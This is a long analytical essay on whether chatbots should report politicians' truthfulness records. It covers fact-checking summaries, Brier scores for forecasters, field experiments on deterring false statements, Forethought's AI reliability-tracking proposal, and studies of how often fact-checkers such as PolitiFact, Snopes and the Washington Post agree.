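A user who has read all of Senator X's corrections still has to decide whether to believe the senator's next claim. Few users can check it themselves, because they don't have the state budget open and most wouldn't know which line to look at. So they judge the claim by who is speaking, as they do with a doctor or a mechanic. If a chatbot won't tell them how reliable the speaker has been, they will judge the speaker on some other basis.

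In politics, people often judge a speaker's truthfulness by party instead. For *Political Lie Detection* (2017), Woon asked about 1,200 people recruited online how true they thought real statements by politicians were. PolitiFact had already rated every statement. Participants who saw the speaker's name split further along party lines than those who didn't. Averaged over many people, the judgments still followed PolitiFact's ratings with or without the name, except for statements by well-known, highly polarizing figures.

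This partly supports opponents of ratings, since the public can judge truthfulness to some extent without them. But Woon's result is about averages across many people, and a user wondering about a senator is one person with their own party loyalties. The averages were also least accurate for the kind of speaker people probably ask chatbots about most. People already rate politicians, usually on party and reputation. The basic argument for person ratings is that checked statements are better evidence than either.

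### What a running total adds

PolitiFact's running totals for individual politicians are an early version of such a rating. In *New Monkey Cage*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan calls this format "summary fact-checking" and argues that it may discourage politicians from repeating falsehoods, although he concedes that fact-checkers don't choose the statements they check at random.

Nyhan and a group of Dartmouth undergraduates tested the format in 2016 and 2017. *Counting the Pinocchios* (Agadjanian, Bakhru and colleagues, 2019) reports three survey experiments about two prominent elected officials. The experiments compared a negative rating of a single statement with a summary of the official's ratings. The summaries did more to change how accurate people thought the official was and how much they liked the official. Supporters of the official's own party were not consistently more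 resistant than the other side's supporters. That is a bit surprising, because in earlier experiments described by Woon, corrections of Donald Trump's claims improved people's grasp of the facts but did not change their opinion of him.

So summaries persuade people, but a misleading summary would presumably persuade them too. We can't tell from the experiments whether readers ended up with a more accurate view of the two officials. A summary can give readers a more accurate view only if the total is informative about the speaker.

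Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, give some evidence that it does. They rated the 1,005 public figures and organizations that PolitiFact had checked at least three times by October 2020. They scored each verdict 1 for True, 0.8 for Mostly True, 0.6 for Half True, 0.4 for Mostly False, 0.2 for False and 0 for Pants on Fire. The *falsity score* is 1 minus the average. Suppose Senator X's 20 checks are 2 True, 3 Mostly True, 6 Half True, 5 Mostly False, 3 False and 1 Pants on Fire. The scores add up to 10.6, so the average is 0.53 and the falsity score is 0.47.

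Mosleh and Rand found Twitter accounts for 816 of the figures and drew a random sample of 5,000 users who followed at least three of them. They scored each user's exposure by averaging the falsity scores of the rated accounts the user followed, giving more weight to accounts that tweeted more. Users with higher exposure scores tended to share news links from lower-quality outlets. Exposure explained 53 percent of the variation in outlet quality when professional fact-checkers judged the outlets, and 29 percent when a panel of ordinary Americans did, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally. The association barely weakened after they controlled for users' estimated ideology.

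The second figure matters more than the first because falsity scores that only reflected fact-checkers' tastes shouldn't predict much about outlets that a politically balanced panel distrusts. But Mosleh and Rand acknowledge that bias could still explain part of the pattern, because PolitiFact chooses whom and what to check. Some scores also rest on very few checks. With only three, changing one verdict from True to Pants on Fire moves the score by a third of the scale.

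The bigger limitation for a user asking about Senator X is that this evidence is about followers. It doesn't establish that a figure who scores 0.6 is more likely to say something false next month than one who scores 0.3. Testing that would require scoring people in one period and checking how they did in the next, as researchers who study forecasting have done.

### Forecasting records

A forecast with a probability and a deadline is about the easiest kind of statement to grade. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle an argument among meteorologists, who had disagreed for more than fifty years about how to measure whether a weather forecast was any good. His measure, now called the Brier score, is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

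Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles the score for yes-or-no questions.)

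Take two invented commentators who forecast the same five events:

| Event | Happened? | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor wins re-election | Yes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Unemployment passes 5 percent | No | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Education bill becomes law | Yes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| State government shuts down | No | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
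| Senator X resigns | No | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.098** | | **0.183** |

Both were on the right side of 50 percent four times out of five, and both were wrong about unemployment. B's score is almost twice as bad because B was nearly certain about it. But five forecasts are far too few to judge them by. If unemployment had passed 5 percent, A would have scored 0.058 and B 0.0025, and B would have looked like much the better forecaster.

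Unlike any fact-checking scale, the score also gives commentators their best expected result when they announce the probability they actually believe. Suppose a commentator privately thinks an event has probability q but announces p. Their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse.

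The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting records of this kind. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his 2005 study, in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions about politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity before they would take part, which suggests how much professionals dislike being scored publicly.

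A later contest is better evidence for rating individuals. Starting in 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which teams forecast more than 200 world events, with the Brier score as the official metric. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, put its top 2 percent of forecasters in elite groups each year. These forecasters did not slip back toward the average the next year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. Their past scores predicted that they would do well on new questions.

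Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the top forecasters were also told they were "super" and worked alongside other good forecasters, and that both could have helped. Nobody yet knew how they would have done alone and without the label. Still, the evidence for rating forecasters is much stronger than the evidence for any politician's truthfulness score.

Very little political speech is as precise as a forecasting tournament question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of a question about how likely violence in the South China Sea was to kill at least one person during 2013. The question specifies a place, a deadline and a threshold. A senator is more likely to say that the education bill might hurt schools. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent, and that forecasters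 who seem to have been wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or is still to come.

The senator's claims about the past are easier to check, but they don't come with probabilities, so a false statement made with total confidence counts the same as a tentative one. Tournament forecasters can be compared because they answer the same questions, but senators choose their own topics. One may talk mostly about contested budget projections and another about which roads opened last year. A Brier score also doesn't measure honesty in the ordinary sense, since B could have sincerely believed every one of those 95 percent forecasts.

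Commentators who make predictions for a living are the closest fit for rating by track record. The political science site Good Authority argues that columnists who reach millions of readers should have their forecasts scored, and adds that participants in forecasting tournaments who had strong political views moderated them when only accuracy counted. A chatbot that reported a pundit's Brier score on 150 dated forecasts would be rating a person, but it's hard to see a good objection if the pundit had made that many forecasts clear enough to score.

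### Does the threat of a bad rating make politicians more accurate?

The benefits described so far go to the listener. Ratings might also change what speakers say, and researchers have run two field experiments on this.

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided 1,169 legislators from nine US states with PolitiFact affiliates into three groups before the November 2012 election. Legislators in one group got three letters between August and October reminding them of their state's affiliate, describing how a negative rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, and showing two sample "Pants on Fire" rulings. A second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, in case legislators are more careful whenever they think someone is watching. The third group got no letters.

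Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who received a PolitiFact rating of Half True or worse, or whose claims someone questioned in the press. They made up 1.3 percent of the legislators who got warnings (5 people) and 2.8 percent of the other two groups combined (22 people). Legislators who got neutral letters did not differ significantly from those who got nothing, so the content of the warnings seems to have mattered.

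Cutting public criticism by more than half is impressive for three letters, but the result depends on 27 people. For PolitiFact ratings alone, the count was 4 against 14, which was not statistically significant. The combined result was significant (p = 0.028), but on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. It would not have been significant with two more criticized legislators in the warned group. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators spoke less, but they couldn't rule out that those legislators had made fewer specific claims.

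For *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2026), Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, and followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had said something false the week before, and Pagella Politica published a check of one of that politician's false statements. The fact-checker tagged the politician on Twitter, and the researchers ran video ads about the check on popular websites and social media, aimed at the two postal districts around parliament.

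The ten politicians it checked made about 0.38 fewer false statements a week, compared with an average of 0.67 before the intervention, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since people picked just after a bad week tend to do better the next. Mattozzi and colleagues tested for this by treating the other eligible politicians as if they had been picked. Those politicians improved too, but by less than half as much.

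However, the checked politicians made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of those statements was too vague to check. They did not make more correct statements. A score based on checked statements would still improve, even though voters had learned nothing more. The Brier score avoids this weakness by requiring a number.

Both experiments tested verdicts on single statements, so they support publishing claim verdicts at least as much as they support rating people. Mattozzi and colleagues do offer one reason to think a running total would deter politicians more than separate verdicts. Politicians who had received a negative check in the previous year responded more strongly than those who hadn't, which fits the idea that each additional negative check harms a politician more than the last. If so, making the checks easier to add up should increase their deterrent effect. But only two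 of the ten politicians had a negative check in the previous year, so this is a hint at most.

### Proposals for AI reliability tracking

Pagella Politica was able to check one of these politicians a week. An AI system could check thousands of statements, and the proposals in *Design Sketches* (2025) start from that possibility. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. One of its proposals, reliability tracking, is a browser tool that would rate public figures on their past statements and attach a warning to the unreliable ones.

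The tool would compile a database of a person's public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then judge whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true, and whether the person kept the promises on time. Each type of claim would get its own rating. Forethought estimates the cost at between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, depending on how many claims the tool examines and how carefully. It also reports that early prototypes exist.

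Random sampling is the most valuable part of this approach. If the model's verdicts are good enough, checking a random sample of everything a senator said in public would give a direct estimate of how often the senator is wrong. Fact-checkers' ratings can't give that estimate because fact-checkers choose which statements to check.

Forethought acknowledges that vague claims and controversial subjects are hard to rate. For vague claims, its best guess is to average over the plausible interpretations. This would stop a politician from escaping a rating by being vague, but the score would depend heavily on which interpretations the model included. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the subject as controversial. Letting users choose sources seems like a mistake when rating a person, because two users could see opposite, official-looking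 ratings of the same senator and go back to judging by party. Marking the claim as controversial and leaving it out of the rating is safer.

People would also try to game the ratings by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting posts that aged badly. Forethought would separately measure who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It expects unreliable people to attack the tool and perhaps build rival tools. It thinks auditable methods are probably essential for trust, and suggests that a transparent method would also help against lawsuits.

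Forethought hopes tracking will change what public figures find worthwhile. In what it calls a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that liars face little penalty, so people keep lying. In a high-honesty equilibrium, lies are unusual enough that others bother to investigate and punish them. Cheap tracking might move a society from the first to the second. The two field experiments weakly support this, but they measured small effects over a few weeks, which is far from a change in a whole political culture.

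A rating of Senator X with reasonable safeguards might look like this:

> Senator X is often wrong about the state budget. I took a random sample of 20 budget claims from the past two years, and 12 were inaccurate. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. Of 20 claims about roads and bridges, 1 was inaccurate. All 40 claims are listed here with my sources. The senator's office disputes two of the findings, and its reply is attached. I can't tell from this whether the senator meant to mislead anyone.

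This record is much better than a score of 4 out of 10. Because it is split by topic, a user who distrusts the senator's budget figures can still heed a warning about a bridge. The range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a sample of 200 with the same share of errors would narrow it to about 53 to 67 percent. The list lets anyone find a bad verdict and complain about it.

The attached reply goes beyond Forethought's sketch, which gives the person rated no right of reply. The closest provision is in a separate proposal for tracing where claims come from, which would let people object to individual links in the chain of evidence. A developer that rates people should at least publish their replies, but it also needs to act on them. If the senator's office shows that a verdict was wrong, the developer should change the rating for every user who asks afterward.

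With all this attached, a person rating comes close to an attributed record. The main difference is that the model judges the claims itself and adds an explicit conclusion, "often wrong". If the sample is fair, someone who accepts that a model can judge single claims has little reason to object to its counting the results.

### Would a private answer deter anyone?

The legislators in the American experiment had reason to fear news coverage. According to Mattozzi and colleagues, the letters warned that lying puts a politician's career at risk "but only when those lies are exposed." In Italy, the researchers made the exposure about as public as they could. But when a chatbot tells a user that a senator exaggerates, it exposes the senator to only one person, and the senator never hears of it.

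The Italian results give a reason to doubt that this would work. Mattozzi and colleagues found no change among the checked politicians' party colleagues or among members of the same parliamentary committees, even though the online ads were meant to make sure that everyone knew about the checks. The effect seems to have depended on being publicly named. The American letters did work on people who hadn't been named, but those letters spelled out the threat of a public rating.

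Millions of private answers could influence politicians indirectly by shifting votes. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, ran an experiment with 1,000 people and found that AI credibility scores changed how they judged political news. The scores reduced the influence of party bias and of distrust in institutions, and had more effect than likes and shares. The scores were for news items, but people would probably also respond to a similar score for a senator.

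Even so, a politician has to connect a lie with its penalty to be deterred, and a senator who loses three points in the polls can't tell which false statement caused the drop or whether a chatbot contributed. Campaign staff could find out by asking the chatbot about their candidate every week and watching for changes, and some surely would. But if the chatbot's answer depends on web searches, staff may find it easier to fill the web with flattering pages than to make the candidate more careful. If the answer depends on what the model learned in training, a correction made today might not affect it for months.

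A developer who wanted the ratings to deter false statements would have to publish them with dates, evidence and a record of every change, and have the chatbot quote the published version to everyone. Reporters could then write about a senator's rating, opponents could put it in ads, and the senator could see it fall after a false statement and recover after a correction. That would recreate most of the conditions in the Italian experiment. It would also expose the developer to the legal risks of publishing ratings of named people. Publishing ratings would make sense only for public figures. The brother-in-law has no public record to sample, and a developer has no business publishing a score to discourage him from talking about vaccines.

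## How often professional fact-checkers agree

An attributed record about Senator X consists of fact-checkers' rulings, as do most ratings of politicians so far. If other editors would have given the senator six bad rulings instead of nine, the record reflects the editors as much as the senator. Researchers have tested for this by comparing rulings on statements that two organizations checked separately. Their conclusions range from almost perfect agreement to a "widespread lack of consistency", but their numbers differ much less.

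### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure is the share of claims on which two fact-checkers gave the same verdict. It flatters people who nearly always give the same answer, since two fact-checkers who called everything false without reading it would agree 100 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

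κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but kept their own overall mix. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two checkers each rate 90 of the same 100 claims false, and agree on 90 of the 100:

| | B says false | B says true | Total |
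|---|---|---|---|
| **A says false** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A says true** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two checkers each call 90 percent of claims false, by chance they would both say "false" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of claims and "true" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 percent of claims, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had called half the claims false, with the same 90 percent agreement, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

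The low kappa comes from the second row. When A says a claim is false, B agrees 85 times out of 90, but when A says it's true, B agrees only 5 times out of 10. Real fact-checking has about the same imbalance between true and false ratings. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), professional fact-checkers give a rating of true to only 8 percent of the claims they check.

Kappa can look too harsh in such cases. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on calibrating language models' judgments, reports a question to which human annotators answered yes only 11.8 percent of the time. Kappa was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1, an alternative that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846. For the invented table above, kappa is 0.44 and AC1 would be 0.88. A reader can't learn from either number that B usually confirms A's "false" verdicts but confirms A's "true" verdicts only half the time,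 so it's better to look at the whole table when researchers publish one.

Basic kappa also counts every mismatch equally, so on PolitiFact's six-step scale, two rulings one step apart count as the same amount of disagreement as True and Pants on Fire. Weighted versions of kappa count near misses as partial agreement, but someone has to choose the weights.

### True or false

The highest agreement figures come from Amazeen, who compared how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker judged claims in television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The comparison covered 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of them had checked. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists agreement rates of 95 to 100 percent, depending on which of the three had checked the claims. The lowest rate was for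 19 claims from 2012 that the Fact Checker and PolitiFact had checked but FactCheck.org had not. Together, the rates work out to roughly three disagreements in 150 claims.

Amazeen treated every grade of inaccuracy as the same, so One Pinocchio and Pants on Fire counted as agreement. Amazeen told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that this was because earlier work had found little correspondence between the two organizations' scales. Any comparison that includes FactCheck.org has to do something similar, because FactCheck.org doesn't give grades. But combining the grades makes it hard for fact-checkers to disagree. They mostly pick claims that look doubtful, so they find something wrong with most of them. If two organizations each found fault with 95 percent of the claims, they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance alone.

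*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) also reported nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. The Post's database of false and misleading claims that Donald Trump made as president has 30,573 entries because the Post's staff tried to evaluate everything he said. The researchers searched it for 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, matching them by wording, topic and date, and found 77.4 percent of them.

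Those matches are weak evidence of agreement because the database includes only statements that earned at least two Pinocchios, so a match couldn't have shown the Post calling a statement true. The 22.6 percent without a match could include statements the Post's staff missed as well as some they checked and considered accurate or only slightly shaded. Half True statements were missing from the database most often, at 35 percent compared with about 20 percent for the worse grades, as one would expect if some of the gaps were disagreements.

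A search in the other direction is more informative. Markowitz and colleagues looked in the Post's database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found only one. Since the Post was trying to log every falsehood, more should have turned up if the two organizations often disagreed. They searched only for the exact wording, though, so they could have missed some. In a separate random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes, a site best known for debunking internet rumors, had covered eight. Neither contradicted PolitiFact on any of them.

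The four researchers also fact-checked ten of the statements themselves, without looking at any published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight. On the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to rate it that way.

Hesitation of this kind was much more common in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge individual claims from chatbots' answers about the news. The specialists were supposed to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another. Because about a fifth of the claims in the second set were false, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on roughly 80 percent of them. Experts in the same project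 reached 0.72 when judging whether an answer was politically neutral, which most people would expect to be the harder question.

Most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two careful people could find the same list of governments and disagree about whether it justifies the word "most".

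In the studies of ads and presidents, fact-checkers chose statements because they looked wrong, and many were badly wrong. The claims in NewsBench came from chatbots' answers, where the doubtful part may be one word that slightly overstates the facts. The findings therefore don't really contradict each other. A user who pastes in a line from Senator X's speech could be asking about either kind of claim.

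Fact-checkers agree even less about causes and consequences. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2015 study in which Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared PolitiFact, the Fact Checker and FactCheck.org on three disputed subjects. The organizations agreed that climate change exists. They disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism. Marietta and colleagues worried that readers who want guidance on polarized subjects won't get it consistently. That seems right about the debt, where a verdict depends partly on a forecast, but their climate result shows that fact-checkers can agree on a politically polarized subject.

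### How bad is it?

In 2017 Chloe Lim, a political science doctoral student at Stanford, circulated a draft comparing PolitiFact's and the Fact Checker's rulings on 2016 presidential candidates. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), she reported a kappa of 0.52 for their agreement and called this much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers being bad at their jobs.

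Poynter published a reply with comments from the fact-checkers. Its writer had previously run a fact-checking site that used ratings, so he wasn't a neutral party, but his main objection is simple arithmetic. Lim had lined up the two scales like this:

| Step | PolitiFact | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto check mark |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios |
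| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios |

No statement got a 1 from one organization and a 4 or 5 from the other. Lim counted two ratings as opposites if one was 3 or lower and the other was 4 or higher, so even ratings one step apart could be opposites. This happened with seven statements. PolitiFact called four of them Mostly False while the Post gave them Two Pinocchios, and it called the other three Half True while the Post gave them Three Pinocchios.

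Poynter counted 15 opposites in Lim's tables rather than 14, so about half of them were pairs of neighboring grades. The organizations rated the other eight statements at least two steps apart, about one in nine of all the statements they had both checked. The reply was right that "completely opposite" was misleading, but these larger disagreements are still a problem.

The fact-checkers also objected to how Lim matched the scales. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor, said that One Pinocchio could be equivalent to either Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to either Half True or Mostly False. Glenn Kessler of the Post called the line between two and three Pinocchios fuzzy. These are fair criticisms of the study, but if the editors can't translate one scale into the other, a reader who sees Two Pinocchios on one site and Mostly False on another can't tell whether the two organizations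 disagree.

The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), is milder than the draft. It reports that PolitiFact and the Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of Half True or Mostly False. Lim partly blames politicians who are deliberately ambiguous. The final data covered 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 by the Fact Checker, with 77 statements in common. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two organizations agreed on 49 of those, or 64 percent. The kappa of 0.52 comes from the draft, which had about 70 statements in common, and shouldn't be quoted as the published result.

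Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in Trump's statements. PolitiFact and the Post had both rated 109 of them, and the correlation between the PolitiFact grades and the number of Pinocchios was 0.451. Squared, that is about 0.20, so one organization's ratings account for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Most mismatched ratings differed by one category, and six differed by two. The organizations agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Pinocchios for Half True statements looked random. The correlation would probably be higher across the full scales, because the Post's database leaves out everything better than Two Pinocchios, and a narrow range usually lowers a correlation.

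One of the largest gaps between ratings was for Trump's claim "I've won awards on environmental protection." The Washington Post gave it Four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it Half True. Trump had won one personal award, for donating land in New York State where he had planned but never built a golf course. The fact-checkers differed on how much credit to give him for one such award when he had claimed several.

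The paper *VeriTaS* (2026) found that labels such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios" often mix several properties. Its test cases for automated fact-checking score claims separately for whether they are true and whether they leave out crucial context, along with two properties for images and video. On a single scale, a statement that is half wrong and one that is accurate but misleading can both be rated Half True. Statements that bundle several claims, which Nieminen and Sankari counted, cause a similar problem because two fact-checkers can agree on every claim and still weigh them differently.

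Fact-checkers may not know exactly why they chose a grade. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several found it hard to explain how they get from the evidence to a verdict, and one called it "instinct".

### When different ratings aren't a disagreement

Lee and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. They collected 11,639 Snopes checks and 10,710 PolitiFact checks from January 2016 to August 2022 and used software to find pairs about the same claim. It found 749 pairs, and the ratings were identical in 521 of them, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then went through the other 228 by hand and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

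| Reason the ratings differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a more specific label, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes said Unproven and PolitiFact said False, because of timing | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

They concluded that only one of the 749 pairs was a real conflict, which is a very different result from 69.6 percent.

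The 57 pairs about different claims were software errors. For example, Snopes rated True the claim that five people died in the January 6 Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rated False the claim that only one person died that day. Those rulings are consistent, so it makes sense to discard the pair. But the researchers looked for such errors only among pairs with different ratings. The errors made up a quarter of those pairs, which matches the software's error rate in testing. If a quarter of the other 521 pairs are also wrong, about 130 of the apparent agreements are between rulings on different claims. Both sites rate most of the claims they check as false, so the software could easily pair two different rumors with the same rating.

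The 59 pairs with a different focus are more debatable. One pair concerned a rumor that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise in 2022. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets.

Setting this pair aside is reasonable when asking whether the fact-checkers agreed about the pay raise, but not when asking whether they grade alike. PolitiFact gave the rumor some credit for the office budgets and Snopes gave it none. The adjustment removes this difference in scaling, which is what Lim and Markowitz et al. were trying to measure.

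The one remaining contradiction looks similar to the pairs that the researchers decided were not real contradictions. In a 2014 column, Ben Carson, who later ran for president, wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it Mostly False. The sites agreed about what Carson wrote, so the researchers could also have classified this pair as a difference in focus. They probably counted it as a contradiction because the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

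Lee and colleagues knew the ratings when they sorted the pairs, and they settled differences of opinion by discussion. Other researchers might have found five contradictions, or none. The agreement rate depends heavily on what one is willing to set aside:

| What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Identical ratings, all 749 pairs | 69.6% |
| Identical ratings, without the 57 pairs about different claims | 75.3% |
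| Identical ratings, also without the 98 pairs with a more specific Snopes label | 87.7% |
| No contradiction, as Lee and colleagues judged it | 99.9% |

The two middle rates are somewhat too high because they exclude the software's errors only from the disagreements. The last row is still good evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact very rarely reach opposite conclusions about a popular rumor, though not that they would give it the same grade.

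In one of the 13 pairs that differed because of timing, Snopes rated a rumor about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine Unproven on April 9, 2021. PolitiFact rated it False three days later, in an article that cited the Snopes check. Fact-checkers read each other's work, so when two of them agree, the second hasn't always worked independently. Uscinski had argued that agreement between fact-checkers might come from shared political bias, but it could also come from their reading each other's checks.

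### The same rate in Brazil

*Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) compared how five Brazilian fact-checking groups checked the 2022 presidential debates. Altuncu and colleagues report that 142 of the 600 checks overlapped and that the groups agreed on 97 of those (68 percent). Lelo describes this as a widespread lack of consistency and attributes it to the groups' conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words.

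Lim found 64 percent agreement, Lelo found 68 percent, and Lee and colleagues found 70 percent before adjustment. Lim concluded that fact-checkers disagree more often than one might suppose, Lelo concluded that the inconsistency casts doubt on what fact-checking contributes to democracy, and Lee and colleagues concluded that agreement is high. The three studies used different scales and different ways of matching claims, so the figures are close partly by luck. The conclusions differ more because of how the researchers treated the remaining third than because of how often the fact-checkers agreed.

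The Brazilian disagreements are harder to explain away than the American ones because all five groups were covering the same debates. That makes it less likely that one group checked a different version of a rumor or wrote before the evidence came in. Checking what politicians say live is also closer to answering a question about Senator X than most of Snopes's work is.

In *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, the philosophers Fernández-Roldan and Teira (2024) go further than Lelo and argue that political fact-checkers do not deliver reproducible results today, meaning roughly that another fact-checker following the same procedure couldn't be relied on to reach the same score. This is true of the middle grades but too pessimistic about plain falsehoods, such as a claim that Congress raised its own pay, which would fail at any of these organizations.

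### Most claims get only one check

All these rates describe the few statements that at least two organizations chose to check. Lim's 77 shared statements account for 154 of the 1,503 checks in the final data, or about one in ten. Lee and colleagues matched 6.4 percent of Snopes's checks with one from PolitiFact. Altuncu and colleagues collected English-language checks by 39 organizations from 1995 to 2025, and found that only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6 percent, were checked by more than one organization. They set a strict threshold for matching and couldn't include the Washington Post, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. They also mention that other researchers put the share at about 10 percent in a collection covering 95 languages.

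The 77.4 percent overlap for Trump's statements is the exception because the Post tried to log everything he got wrong, which no one has done for an ordinary senator. An organization that checks nearly everything will cover most of what another one picks.

Agreement rates cover only claims that more than one fact-checker rated, which limits how far they generalize. Those claims are usually famous, and often widely known to be false. Nobody knows how often a second organization would have agreed with PolitiFact about claims that only PolitiFact checked, such as a state senator's remark on highway spending.

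Second opinions are also becoming scarcer. Duke Reporters' Lab (2026), which counts fact-checking projects worldwide, recorded 10 new ones in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. On June 1, 2026, 437 were active. The Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025. Amazeen, Marietta, Lim and Markowitz all used that column in their comparisons, so nobody can repeat those studies on politicians' current statements. A chatbot's record for Senator X would also have no rulings from the column after it ended, and a reader could mistake the gap for an improvement in the senator's accuracy.

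### Repeating a verdict and repeating a grade

A model that relies on fact-checkers can pass on their finding about the facts or their grade. For the pay-raise rumor, it could say:

> Congress did not give itself a raise in 2022. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that lawmakers' salaries have been the same since 2009. A 2022 spending bill did increase their office budgets.

Or it could say that PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False. Both answers are accurate, but only the second depends on which organization the model consulted. If the search had turned up Snopes first, the rating would have been "False." The second answer also doesn't tell the user which part of the claim had some truth to it.

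According to *Show Me the Work*, Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy already publish verdicts of one or more sentences instead of a label. Fact-checkers interviewed for the paper defended labels on the grounds that readers understand them instantly, which matters to a newspaper because it has to compete for attention. A chatbot has much less reason to use labels, because its user has already asked the question and expects an answer in sentences.

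The case for leaving out the grade is weaker at the ends of the scale. If PolitiFact rated something Pants on Fire, another organization would almost certainly call it false too, so the user loses little by hearing the label. In the middle of the scale, the model should give the reason for the ruling, because the user learns very little from "PolitiFact rated it Half True." It's more useful to hear that the senator's figure was correct but came from a year when the state counted unemployment differently.

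A model should also avoid converting ratings from one fact-checker's scale to another's. Holan's and Kessler's comments suggest that the editors wouldn't endorse turning Three Pinocchios into "mostly false" to make a record read smoothly. The model should say exactly how many organizations checked a claim, because "fact-checkers found" implies several, and most claims were checked by only one. If a second article relied on the first, as PolitiFact's article on the DMX rumor partly did, the model shouldn't present the two as independent confirmation.

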